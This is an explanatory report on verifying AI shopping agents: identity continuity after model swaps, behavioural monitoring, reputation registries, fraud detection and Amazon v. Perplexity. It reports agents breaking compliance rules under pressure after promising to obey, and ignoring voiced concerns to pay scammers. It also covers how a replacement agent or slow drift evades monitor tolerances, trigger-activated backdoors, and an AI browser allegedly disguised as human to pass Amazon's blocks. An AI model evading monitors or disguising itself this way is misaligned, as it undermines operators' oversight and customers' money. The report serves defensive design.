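Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, defines continuity as a sufficiently small difference between an agent's responses at two times. If B(*A*, *t*) is the probability of each response that agent *A* might give to each input at time *t*, the agent is the same when:

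*D*(B(*A*, *t*) ‖ B(*A*, *t*′)) < ε

*D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The definition does not set a value for ε. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a threshold near zero would fail an unchanged agent. Menon also suggests storing a hash of the agent's usual behaviour and counting how many bits differ in a later hash. This method needs a hash that gives similar values for similar behaviour, which an ordinary hash does not.

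Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, measure the normal variation first. They run the old agent on a set of tasks, then run it again in a fresh session. Next they replace only the model, keeping the instructions, memory and tasks, and run the tasks once more. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the old agent's success rates in its two runs and *r*ₙ the new agent's rate. They report drift when

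|*r*ₙ − *r*₁| > |*r*₁ − *r*₂|

and the 95% confidence interval for *r*ₙ − *r*₁ excludes zero.

A shopping company could adapt this by giving its agent the same 200 practice errands twice. Suppose the old agent orders the wrong size in 4% of errands the first time and 5% the second. A new model that gets 5% wrong would be within normal variation, but one that gets 12% wrong would have drifted.

Kang and colleagues tested compliance decisions at work, not purchases. In 96 multiple-choice tasks from 12 regulated fields, the agent had to follow a rule, often while someone urged it to break the rule. They ran each task five times with each of three open-weight models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) in each of four versions of the setup, for a total of 5,760 runs. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers.

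With the full instructions and memory, GLM chose a compliant action in 93.8% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and Gemma in 97.1%. Repeating a model's run changed its rate by no more than 0.8 percentage points. Replacing one model with another gave these results:

| Models exchanged | Difference in compliance | 95% confidence interval | Drift reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and Gemma | 3.3 points | 0.7 to 6.2 | Yes |
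| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 points | 0.1 to 5.3 | Yes |
| GLM and DeepSeek | 0.7 points | −1.8 to 3.5 | No |

The second result is weak because its interval barely excludes zero and Kang and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons. The third does not prove that the agent stayed the same, because the interval allows a difference of up to 3.5 points. To establish continuity, an operator would need to choose a tolerance in advance and require the whole interval to fall within it. An average can also hide changes. Two models that each break the rules in 6% of runs might do so in different situations, and that difference may matter to a customer.

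Models reloaded with the same files did not all behave the same way. Adding the persona and memories, which recorded the agent resisting pressure on three occasions, raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no significant effect on the other two models. Telling an agent that its model had changed and that it should keep to its established principles had no significant effect on any of the three models.

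Drift can also come from a poorly designed test rather than from the agent. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied Ada, a research assistant with a written personality. When Tanner filled Ada's input with 155,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), its answers to a challenge about its identity stopped opening with "I" and began with "This", as the underlying model's did. The filler was the same bureaucratic text repeated. In a later experiment with varied text, Tanner found no measurable drift through 150,000 tokens. The study covered only one agent and did not involve shopping, but a company that tests its agent on repetitive sample orders could make the same mistake.

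### Asking the agent who it is

The easiest continuity check is to ask the agent whether it is still the same and will still follow its rules. This was useless in Kang and colleagues' experiment, because every model promised strong or absolute compliance in every run before seeing the task. The models then broke the rules in about 3% to 6% of runs with the full setup.

An agent may know a fact about itself but not use it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, gave 16 invented identities to agents running on three versions of GPT-5.6 and collected 1,536 responses. Each identity included a name, a "parent" agent from which it descended, a mission and a way of addressing its collaborator. When asked for the parent, the agents named it in all 48 combinations of identity and model, but they named it in only one of 48 when asked to describe who they were and where they came from.

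This was partly due to how the question was worded. In a follow-up with eight of the identities and one model, asking explicitly for each item raised the number of descriptions that included the name, parent and form of address from none to seven. Scores also depended on the grader. On half of the collected responses, Claude Opus 5's average score was 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's. A different questioner or grader could therefore make an unchanged agent appear to have drifted. The tests used assigned identities in separately started agents, none of which changed models partway through or bought anything.

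An agent can also lose its assigned identity while its stored files remain intact. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates a personal assistant called Paul that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automatic status checks, the assistant began referring to Paul as somebody else. It also told its user that it could not message him on Discord, although they were already using Discord.

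The fault was in the harness, which supplied Paul's instructions when a session started but left them out when the session resumed, even though the conversation history was still there. In one logged test, the system prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model) shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn.

Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault with the same model. When resumed turns lacked the instructions, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, such as treating Paul as another person or not recognising the chat channel. None of the 20 sessions with the instructions on every turn failed. More status checks did not raise the failure rate. Many details about Paul in the conversation could preserve the persona for a while, as none of 20 such sessions lost it on the next turn. Restoring the instructions when the test question was asked prevented the failure in all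 ten sessions tested.

Some agents appeared to recover without the instructions, as 13 of the 37 affected went back to talking normally after the user pointed out the mistake. In a later, larger test, Fraile Navarro asked the recovered agents whom he was talking to. Only one of 18 answered as Paul, and the rest answered as Claude, the model's default persona. In sessions that kept the instructions, all 17 answered as Paul. These figures use a scoring method that he revised after graders disagreed, but his original method gave a similar result, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

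The experiment covered a persona, one model and one kind of software fault, so it does not show how often shopping agents lose their instructions. But a rule such as "ask before buying from an unfamiliar shop" could be in the block that the harness left out. The agent would keep its key, model, server and conversation history, and a hash of the stored instructions would still match. A lineage check therefore needs to cover what the harness sends to the model as well as what the operator has stored.

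### Detecting a change from outside

The player cannot see what her agent's harness sends to the model, or which model it uses. Several research projects try to work this out from the agent's behaviour. *AgentTrace* (2026) considers an adversary who secretly replaces the model but leaves the tools and surrounding software unchanged. An auditor gives the agent chosen tasks, observes how it calls its tools and responds to errors, and compares the results with those of known models. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) repeats a fixed set of tasks over time to check which model serves a coding agent. It can answer "unknown", and it treats a match as evidence about behaviour rather than proof of which weights are running.

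*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) looks for changes in an agent's model and hidden instructions through conversation alone, without earlier examples from that agent. *AgentAssay* (2026) is for developers who can see more than the conversation. It reduces the record of an agent's actions to 14 numbers and compares the agent's current version with a proposed replacement.

The player might learn from these methods that her agent's model had changed, but she would not learn whether the company had authorised the change or whether the new model was good at buying rackets. The methods also require someone to keep testing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current agent frameworks do not keep the cross-session records of normal behaviour that such monitoring needs.

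### Fingerprints from refusals, delays and trade sizes

Ordinary transactions can provide some of this information without test questions. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a behavioural fingerprint for agents that trade on financial platforms. The fingerprint in its hypothetical example records that, over 30 days, the agent refused 3% of requests, sent 95% of its responses within 220 milliseconds, and made trades averaging $5,000.

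The verifier stores a baseline and a tolerance, τ, for each measurement. It raises an alarm if any measurement satisfies:

|current value − baseline| > τ

Each measurement can change for harmless reasons. A busy server increases the delay, and an agent may refuse more requests because it receives more bad ones. Average trade size is more directly connected to money, but it changes with the customer's needs.

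Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement agent goes undetected if it keeps every measurement within its tolerance. They suggest adding measurements and setting the tolerances statistically, for example at a fixed number of standard deviations. This makes evasion harder but also causes more false alarms. If a system has 20 independent measurements and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

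Even a large set of measurements will miss a hidden instruction that has not yet taken effect. The *Systematic Survey* describes backdoors in a model's weights that change nothing until a particular trigger appears. An agent with such a backdoor could shop normally for months, then misdirect one expensive order.

### A baseline that moves with the agent

Gradual change causes a different problem. Suppose the player's agent buys her sports supplies every week. Its orders average $50, with a standard deviation of $10, and the monitoring software raises an alarm at $80, three standard deviations above the average. After a model update the agent begins to choose slightly dearer products, and its orders grow by 5% a week. For simplicity, assume one order a week at exactly the new average. After ten weeks it costs:

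$50 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $81

If the software keeps the original baseline, it raises the alarm in week 10. If it resets the baseline every week to the previous week's order, the alarm level moves up as well:

| Week | Order | Alarm level with a fixed baseline | Alarm level with a weekly reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $52.50 | $80 | $80.00 |
| 5 | $63.81 | $80 | $90.78 |
| 9 | $77.57 | $80 | $103.87 |
| 10 | $81.44 | $80 (alarm) | $107.57 |

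With the weekly reset, each order is only 5% above the last, so the software would not measure an increase of more than $30 until orders had passed $600, after about a year.

A running total of deviations from the baseline can catch the trend sooner than the fixed alarm. Ramil and colleagues mention one such method, CUSUM. If the software ignores the first $5 of each week's excess over the $50 baseline, adds the rest to the total and raises an alarm when the total passes $50, it detects this trend in week 8. It still has to keep the original baseline for comparison.

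A fixed baseline will eventually be wrong for legitimate reasons, such as rising prices or the player's daughter taking up tennis. Somebody has to be able to reset it, but if the monitoring software or the agent can do so alone, the new baseline will include any slow drift in the agent's behavior. The player should approve the new baseline after seeing the original and current averages side by side. Shops and banks can keep their own records of past orders, which the agent's company cannot rewrite.

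### Continuity and trust

Even a perfect continuity check would not show that an agent deserves trust. Suppose the agent's company installs a better model, tests it and records the approval. The agent then stops ordering children's sizes for adults and finds lower prices. A behavioural check would detect a large change, but the person the agent shops for would have no reason to prefer the old one.

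Now suppose a thief takes over the company's server but leaves the agent unchanged. He reads the player's messages and waits for an expensive order whose delivery address he can change. Until then, the agent's refusals, delays, order sizes and choice of rackets all match its baseline. The lineage record may look intact too, because he has not altered the stored state.

An agent that was careless from the start can pass all three continuity checks every week and keep buying the wrong size. The checks carry forward an earlier judgement about the agent, so they are only as reliable as that judgement.

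The checks are still useful because different results call for different responses. If the agent's behaviour changes but its lineage is authorised, the new version needs testing. A break in the lineage calls for an immediate stop, even if the agent is behaving well, because somebody without permission may control it. If neither has changed, the player can keep relying on the evidence that first persuaded her, but the check adds nothing to it.

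### When to ask for a new approval

An open mandate contains the agent's public key, so a company that replaces the key as a routine precaution must currently ask the player to sign again. It can replace the model without asking her if it keeps the key, even though a new model is much more likely than a new key to affect what she receives.

A new owner or operator should always require her approval, even if the agent's behaviour is identical. The new company would control the key and her stored preferences, and could change the agent the next day. New tools, wider spending authority and changes to the rules that protect her money should also always require her approval. Zhao and Zhao make a similar distinction for moves between servers. Someone should authorise any extra ability the new server gives the agent, and a task should stop if an ability it requires is missing.

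Routine model updates are harder because they are too frequent for the company to ask the player about each one. The company could run the old and new versions on the same practice errands and ask the player again only if the results differ by more than a tolerance set beforehand. Otherwise, a notice would be enough. The company has an interest in reporting no drift, so an outside tester should choose the errands when mandates are large or long-running.

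Some events should pause the agent before anyone asks her to approve anything. If the operator restores the agent from last week's backup, its memory will lack this week's orders, and it may buy a second racket. Before the agent acts again, He and Yu require the system to replay the missing events. An unexplained second copy of the agent, a break in the lineage record or a behavioural alarm should also suspend its spending while someone investigates.

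When the player does receive a request, it should describe the effect on her purchases. A message such as "In 200 test errands, the new version spent 9% more and chose the wrong size twice as often" would help her decide whether to renew the mandate more than "Your agent now uses a different model" would.

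## 2026: judging an agent by its record and spending pattern

Continuity checks compare an agent with its own past, so they help only people who already have a reason to trust it. A shop or customer dealing with an agent for the first time may want to know how it has treated others. Past conduct can also help in judging a single purchase. If the tennis player has only bought adult rackets, an order for a child's racket looks odd, although nothing in her mandate forbids it. Of the checks proposed so far, this comparison comes closest to detecting when an agent violates expectations she never wrote down.

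### Three public registries

Companies such as Shufti and Ant International assign agents scores of their own. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed keeping the underlying records on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase, according to Singh (2026). The standard has three registries:

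- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token points to a file with the agent's name, its services and the addresses where other software can reach it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. A reviewer submits a number, labels for what it measures and, optionally, a link to evidence such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry records independent checks. An agent names a validator and supplies a hash of the work. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof, and then records a result.

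These records would help the player's agent choose a racket specialist, but they would not show whether the specialist is still the agent that earned its reviews. The owner can transfer the token, which transfers the record too. A developer in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004* also objected that the language model is not part of the agent's signed identity, so an agent can keep its good reviews after its model is replaced.

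Validation by rerunning a product search can confirm that the specialist's software produced a certain list, but not that the player would like anything on it. A blockchain also preserves false reviews as reliably as honest ones. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a blockchain cannot determine whether a model reasoned correctly or whether the information it retrieved is true.

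### What the registries contained

The identity and reputation registries opened on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry on three blockchains up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
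| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

They found no validation registry operating on these networks. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also leaves out validation because the registry contained too little data. Another analysis, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that agents rarely reviewed each other.

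Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. A shared source does not prove fraud, since unrelated people can receive their first funds from one exchange. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, giving each one similar scores and labels, which looks more like the work of software than of customers. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

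Faking a reputation is easy because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and the contract barely limits the numbers. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, one new rating can move the average to any target τ:

*v* = (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*

Suppose a racket specialist has ten ratings averaging 80, and buyers require an average of 90. A single rating of 190 (11 × 90 − 10 × 80) would raise the average to 90. If the registry capped ratings at 100, the specialist would need ten perfect ratings, costing about three cents in total at the median cost on Base of $0.0027 each. The median agent needed only one perfect rating to reach 90, because most agents had few ratings to outweigh. A very low rating can ruin a rival's score just as cheaply.

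The numbers also measure different things. Some reviewers scored from 0 to 5, others scored from 0 to 100, and hundreds of entries on Base recorded revenue.

An earlier version of the standard, published on Ethereum's website, limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required an agent to sign a permission before a client could review it. According to the same text, fake identities could still inflate a score. The permission would also have let a dishonest agent choose its reviewers. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied accept feedback from any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

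Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring every review to refer to a real payment or task. These changes would stop the crudest attacks. But a seller who also controls the buyer's account can pay himself and then review the sale, so a payment record proves only that money moved. The registry also needs a way to limit how many reviewers one person can create.

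### The price of a fresh start

Online markets had this problem long before AI agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when anyone can drop a name with a bad record and return under a new one. Participants meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the history of every name.

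When names are permanent, people can treat newcomers well and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, so cheating brings no net gain. But if new names are free, a cheat can take the payoff of 2, change names and be treated well as a newcomer in the next round. To remove this incentive, the community has to treat newcomers worse than established members. In the model, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established members sometimes cheat them. Friedman and Resnick observed that new sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices, and new buyers might wait for a cheque to clear before the seller shipped the goods.

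This punishes honest newcomers for something they did not do. If a fraction α of the participants leaves each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff falls from 1 to about:

1 − α / (2 − α)

When a tenth of the participants change each round, the average is about 0.95, a loss of 5%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, as long as names remain free.

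The same dilemma applies to shopping agents, though the exact percentage does not. If shops welcome unknown agents, a company they have banned can return under another name, but if they distrust unknown agents, a good new company's agent starts at a disadvantage to Google's. An agent identity can also take far less effort to create than a new eBay account, because software can register thousands.

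### Deposits, identity checks and rising limits

Charging for each new name makes a bad record more expensive to discard, but the same fee deters poor participants more than wealthy ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, wealthy participants value money one-hundredth as much as poor ones do. Cheating gains 1 extra unit, so the fee must be about 100 to deter the wealthy. Over an average stay of ten rounds, a poor participant gains only about 10 from honest membership and would not join at that fee. A fee low enough for poor participants to join would not stop wealthy ones from cheating.

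A refundable deposit is fairer to honest newcomers, who eventually get it back, but someone must decide when a participant forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick considered this a drawback because people on the internet often distrust central authorities. This drawback matters less in card payments, where networks already set rules for their members. A small company still has to raise the money for the deposit.

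An identity check makes a name hard to replace, so newcomers don't have to be charged. Friedman and Resnick proposed an intermediary that gives each person one permanent pseudonym per community. The intermediary would confirm who is applying, then use a blind signature to sign the pseudonym without seeing it, much like signing a paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The scheme resembles later personhood credentials and, like them, is weakened when people lend their credentials. A check on companies that run agents would also have to identify their owners, or a banned operator could return by registering another company.

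The remaining option is to start a newcomer with a low spending limit and raise it as its record improves. A shop might accept $20 orders from an unknown agent and $300 orders after 50 good ones. This reduces early losses without requiring money in advance, but a patient cheat can behave well until the limit is high enough to make stealing worthwhile. In Friedman and Resnick's model, such slow starts are less efficient than dues because both sides give up trades that would benefit them.

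*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) combines a fee with rising limits and calculates the most a cheat can take. Participants extend trust to each other in amounts of money. To pay an unfamiliar seller, a buyer needs a chain of participants, each of whom trusts the next, with enough unused trust to cover the price. The system reserves that amount until the buyer rates the purchase. A good rating releases the reserved trust and adds new trust equal to the price, while a bad rating destroys the reserved trust. A new seller starts by paying a non-refundable fee, which buys an equal amount of trust from a founding participant.

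Suppose a dishonest seller pays a $20 fee and then makes $80 of honest, well-rated sales. Honest buyers now extend $100 of trust to him, and they can lose at most that much as long as they report bad purchases in time. Opening more accounts doesn't help him, because trust between his own accounts doesn't increase the trust honest buyers extend. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the calculated limit.

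That result mainly confirms that the prototype follows its rule. The rule limits how much a seller can steal but does not make theft unprofitable, since the seller in this example could still take $100 after paying $20. The rule also assumes that the founding participants are honest, so whoever selects them has much of the power of someone who controls an approved list. Authorising a common payment costs $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable when buying a racket but not for the tiny payments agents make for online data.

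For ordinary shopping, the best compromise seems to be checking the identity of the agent's company and setting low initial limits. The company cannot easily abandon its record, and a good newcomer can build one without a large deposit. Fees and deposits make more sense where sellers stay anonymous.

### Which signals survive

An agent with a good record can still make a bad purchase, so a bank or shop may also compare an order with the customer's habits. When an agent buys, the customer's typing, scrolling and device no longer help with this comparison, and an order at three in the morning means little because agents can run at any hour.

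The purchase itself still provides evidence: the amount, the seller, the product, the delivery address, the time since the last order, and whether the final price matches the quoted one. *Agentic Commerce Bench* divides such evidence among five places: the agent's reasoning, the payment request, the payment system, the seller and the principal. It concludes that "No single party observes all five." For the $120 child's racket, the most useful history lies with companies that see individual items:

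| Party | History it can use | Does the racket look odd? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis Warehouse | The player's earlier orders there, item by item | Yes, if she has bought adult rackets before |
| Bank or card network | Her payments to many shops, but not the items | No, since $120 at a tennis shop is ordinary for her |
| Agent's company | Her conversations and the orders the agent has placed | Yes, but the company would be checking its own agent |

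The bank sees a customer's purchases across merchants, so it is better placed to notice a thief buying from five unfamiliar shops in an hour. *Agentic Commerce Bench* attributes the strength of card-fraud scoring to this history, not to better algorithms.

Any check that relies on history has trouble with new customers. A system can safely reject a payment without a valid signature, but if it rejected everyone without a purchase history, nobody could build one. A seller can also distort the history by raising prices slowly until the higher prices look normal, much as gradual drift can move an agent's baseline.

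### Tests of spending-pattern detectors

Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, tested a detector on synthetic payments. Ogunsusi works in credit and fraud risk at American Express. The study measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, the share of bad payments caught:

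F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Adding customers' spending history raised the average score from 52.12% to 67.49%. Then adding information about the agent, such as its identity and spending limit, raised it only to 69.46%. Spending history therefore mattered much more than agent data, at least in this simulation.

The system detected every simulated payment outside an agent's authorised scope, but only 72.27% of simulated payments by compromised agents. The second result is more relevant here because a compromised agent can make payments within its authorised scope.

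Gordon AI employees wrote *Agentic Commerce Bench*, which tests the company's own detector. They generated 20 kinds of improper payment from data on 1,068 real settlements, mostly very small payments for online services. They set the detector's thresholds using only legitimate activity, aiming to send no more than 10% of it for review. In the main test, the detector flagged 6.5% of legitimate sessions but did no better than chance on 8 of the 20 kinds of improper payment.

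The detector caught 96% of reused payment requests and 90% of payments over an agent's limit, but only 3% of cases in which a genuine seller charged 15% to 70% too much. Some legitimate purchases (14.6%) also cost over 15% more than the quoted price, so to catch more overcharging, the detector would have had to refuse about a fifth of legitimate payments.

The company deserves some credit for publishing its own product's failures, but this is not an independent test. The settlements came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments. Neither study used live consumer purchases, so neither shows how well a bank or shop would recognise a purchase the customer did not want.

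### Why most alarms are wrong

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when bad purchases are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of one million purchases are bad. A detector that catches 95% of them finds 950. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 good purchases, it adds 9,990 false alarms, for a total of 10,940. The chance that a flagged purchase is bad is therefore:

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

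Catching more of the bad purchases barely changes this figure. Reducing false alarms changes it a great deal:

| Bad purchases caught | Good purchases flagged | Total alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,990 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 1,949 | 48.7% |
| 95% | 6.5% | 65,885 | 1.4% |

The last row uses the false-alarm rate from *Agentic Commerce Bench*. A vendor's claim to catch 95% of fraud is therefore of little use unless the vendor also gives the false-alarm rate and the share of purchases that are bad. The same applies to a trust score for agents, because if few agents are dishonest, most of those with a suspicious score may be honest.

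Whether 8.7% is good enough depends on the value of the purchases. *Agentic Commerce Bench* puts the cost of one human review at about $1, which is 143 times its median payment of $0.007. Reviewing all 10,940 alarms would cost about $10,940, or $11.52 for each bad purchase found. Review at that cost is worthwhile for $120 rackets but not for payments of less than a cent.

### What to do with a flagged purchase

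If the bank or shop refused every flagged purchase in the first example, it would block more than ten good purchases for each bad one. Ogunsusi's system can also send a purchase for review instead of approving or rejecting it. When an agent is shopping, the customer is usually the best person to review the purchase. The review request should explain why the purchase was flagged: "This is a child's racket, and your earlier rackets were adult size. Do you want it?"

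*ScamWorld* (2026), a test of web agents against online fraud, found that agents that had voiced a concern still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%). When the scam involved credentials, card details or wallet access, they went ahead in only 3 of 360. In 105 tasks, different models reported the same main concern but made opposite decisions. An agent's suspicion is useful evidence, but code outside the model should hold the payment and contact the customer, rather than let the agent answer for them.

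If a thief may have taken over her account, the question should go to the phone number her bank already has.

While a purchase is on hold, the racket may sell out or its price may rise. For a cheap item that she can return, the shop could accept the order and notify her. For an expensive item or an irreversible payment, waiting for her answer makes more sense. If she does not reply, cancelling is usually the safer default, unless she has said otherwise for urgent purchases.

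### Unusual but wanted purchases

People often hire help for purchases they do not normally make, such as a wedding present or equipment for a new sport. The child's racket could be a mistake, or the player's daughter could be taking up tennis. The player's purchase history does not show which, so the pattern check should be used to prompt a question, not to settle whether the purchase is valid.

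A specific instruction should count for more than past purchases. If she has just approved a mandate naming that exact racket on a trusted surface, the fact that it differs from what she usually buys is only weak evidence of a mistake. If the mandate specifies only "a racket under $300", the difference deserves more attention. After she confirms the purchase, the shop can stop questioning children's rackets, but it should not treat her answer as permission for every other unusual order.

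These checks can also be unfair to people whose lives change often or whose records are short. Someone who has just moved, had a child or opened a first bank account will look unusual more often than someone who buys the same groceries every week. If the system refuses their orders as a result, these customers lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

### Privacy and control of the scores

The most effective detector would have data on every item a customer buys from every shop. That data would also be an intimate record of her health, beliefs and family, and collecting it would undo the separation that lets AP2 and Mastercard hide the cart from the bank. Less intrusively, the shop could compare the items with its own records while the bank checks amounts and payees. Each could then ask the other for confirmation without sharing its history. This would miss some patterns that appear only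 in the combined data.

Public reputation systems have a similar conflict. Xiong and colleagues want reviews to refer to real payments, which would make fake reviews harder to write. But on a public blockchain, that reference could link a customer's account to what she bought. In ERC-8004, a reviewer can withdraw feedback, but the registry marks it as withdrawn rather than deleting it. Friedman and Resnick's separate pseudonyms for each community would give reviewers more privacy, although misconduct in one community would then not affect a person's reputation in another.

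Whoever keeps the scores can also decide which agents get work. Ethernal, which sells blockchain tools, warns that a platform with its own reputation system "controls who gets hired". That is a reason to make the records public, but doing so does not remove the problem. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers submitted all 29,444 pieces of feedback. ERC-8004 also leaves serious scoring to outside services, and if most shops used the same service, its operator would have much the same power as a platform.

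An agent company that loses business because of a score should be able to see the main reasons, correct false records and ask someone other than the scorer to review the decision. ERC-8004 partly allows this, since anyone can attach a public response to a review. The scorer cannot reveal its exact thresholds, because a cheat could then stay just below them. But it can publish its error rates and how often appeals succeed, which would let shops judge the score before relying on it.

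## 2026: which businesses accept agents, and who bears the loss

A shop may recognise an agent, find its mandate valid and its record clean, and still refuse to deal with it. If the shop accepts the order and the purchase goes wrong, the customer, the agent's company, the shop or a bank must bear the loss. By November 2026, some large businesses had opened their services to agents and others had banned them. Most of the rules on losses are older than shopping agents, and courts have barely begun to apply them to purchases made by agents.

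### Bank pilots

In 2026, Mastercard and several European banks announced payments made by agents through Mastercard's Agent Pay. Banco Santander's payment went through the bank's live systems under controlled conditions and was not a commercial rollout, according to The Paypers' *Santander and Mastercard finalise EU agentic payment*. The Paypers' *Worldline and ING complete European agentic payment* (2026) describes a cardholder's purchase of an anniversary present. The other two payments, reported in The Paypers' *Mastercard and Rabobank complete AI agent payment in Netherlands* and *Mastercard, Danske Bank complete AI payment*, were nearly identical bookings on Priceless.com, a site Mastercard runs.

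| Bank | Announced | Purchase | Customer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santander | March 2026 | No details given | No details given |
| Rabobank | May 2026 | A coffee tasting | Confirmed with a passkey |
| ING | 2 June 2026 | Concert tickets from a Dutch merchant | Approved the final purchase |
| Danske Bank | 21 September 2026 | A coffee tasting | Confirmed with a passkey |

These payments show that an agent can start a real card payment over existing systems. ING's payment also carried a marker showing the bank that an agent had taken part. But in at least three of the four, the customer approved the purchase herself, so those payments did not test the harder case of a customer who sets limits and leaves the agent to buy within them. On Priceless.com, no independent shop had to decide whether to trust the agent.

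In June 2026, Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified, but gave no count of the live agent transactions it had reported earlier. In a separate release on its OpenAI partnership, Visa described future payments that would stay within a user's permissions, such as spending limits, allowed merchant types or required approvals.

### Everyday use

Meta has provided more evidence of ordinary shopping with Muse, a personal agent it launched in the US and Canada on 8 September 2026. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people had started using it, that shopping was its most common use and that purchases averaged $200.

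News outlets reported Muse's shopping figures differently. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* says that over 25% of users had shopped with Muse, which would be at least 2.5 million people. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* says that more than a quarter of users averaged purchases over $200. Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* applies that quarter only to active users who buy through Muse, in which case the number of shoppers could be far smaller. None of the reports says how many purchases Muse completed without the customer's final approval.

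Uber's figures suggest that agents were still rare elsewhere. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween. Of these, agents placed 500 Uber Eats orders and booked four rides, or about one in 635,000. The count may be too low because an agent that uses the app as if it were the customer is hard to detect.

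Survey evidence is limited. Marketing Brew cites a survey by Feedvisor, which sells software to online retailers, in which more than 15% of consumers used ChatGPT to research products and 10% said they had used it to make a purchase. The article does not give the sample size. PYMNTS's chief executive, Karen Webster, says in the outlet's *Mastercard Helps Danske Bank With Denmark-First Agentic Transaction* that its research found declining interest in delegating authority even as use of AI increased, but she gives no figures. Muse's early users may also be unusually willing to let software spend their money.

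### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case on whether a shop can exclude agents concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the assistant and sued in November 2025. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past Amazon's barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor. It also said that AI agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on Amazon's site, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

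Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law, which forbids, among other things, obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. Amazon's users had given Comet permission to enter their accounts, so the parties disputed whether Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission.

The 2016 precedent *Facebook v. Power Ventures* favoured Amazon. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke a third party's access even if its users had agreed to share their accounts. The court compared this to a bank refusing entry to someone carrying a shotgun, even though a friend had lent them the key to a safe-deposit box there.

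By the same reasoning, the tennis player can let an agent spend her money but cannot give it the right to use a shop's computers. On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney accepted this argument and issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Comet's assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She found that Perplexity had probably entered the accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. The appeals court paused her order about a week later.

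On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because it disagreed with the lower court about who had accessed Amazon. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026) quotes the court's description of the technology. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. The user's own browser then carries them out.

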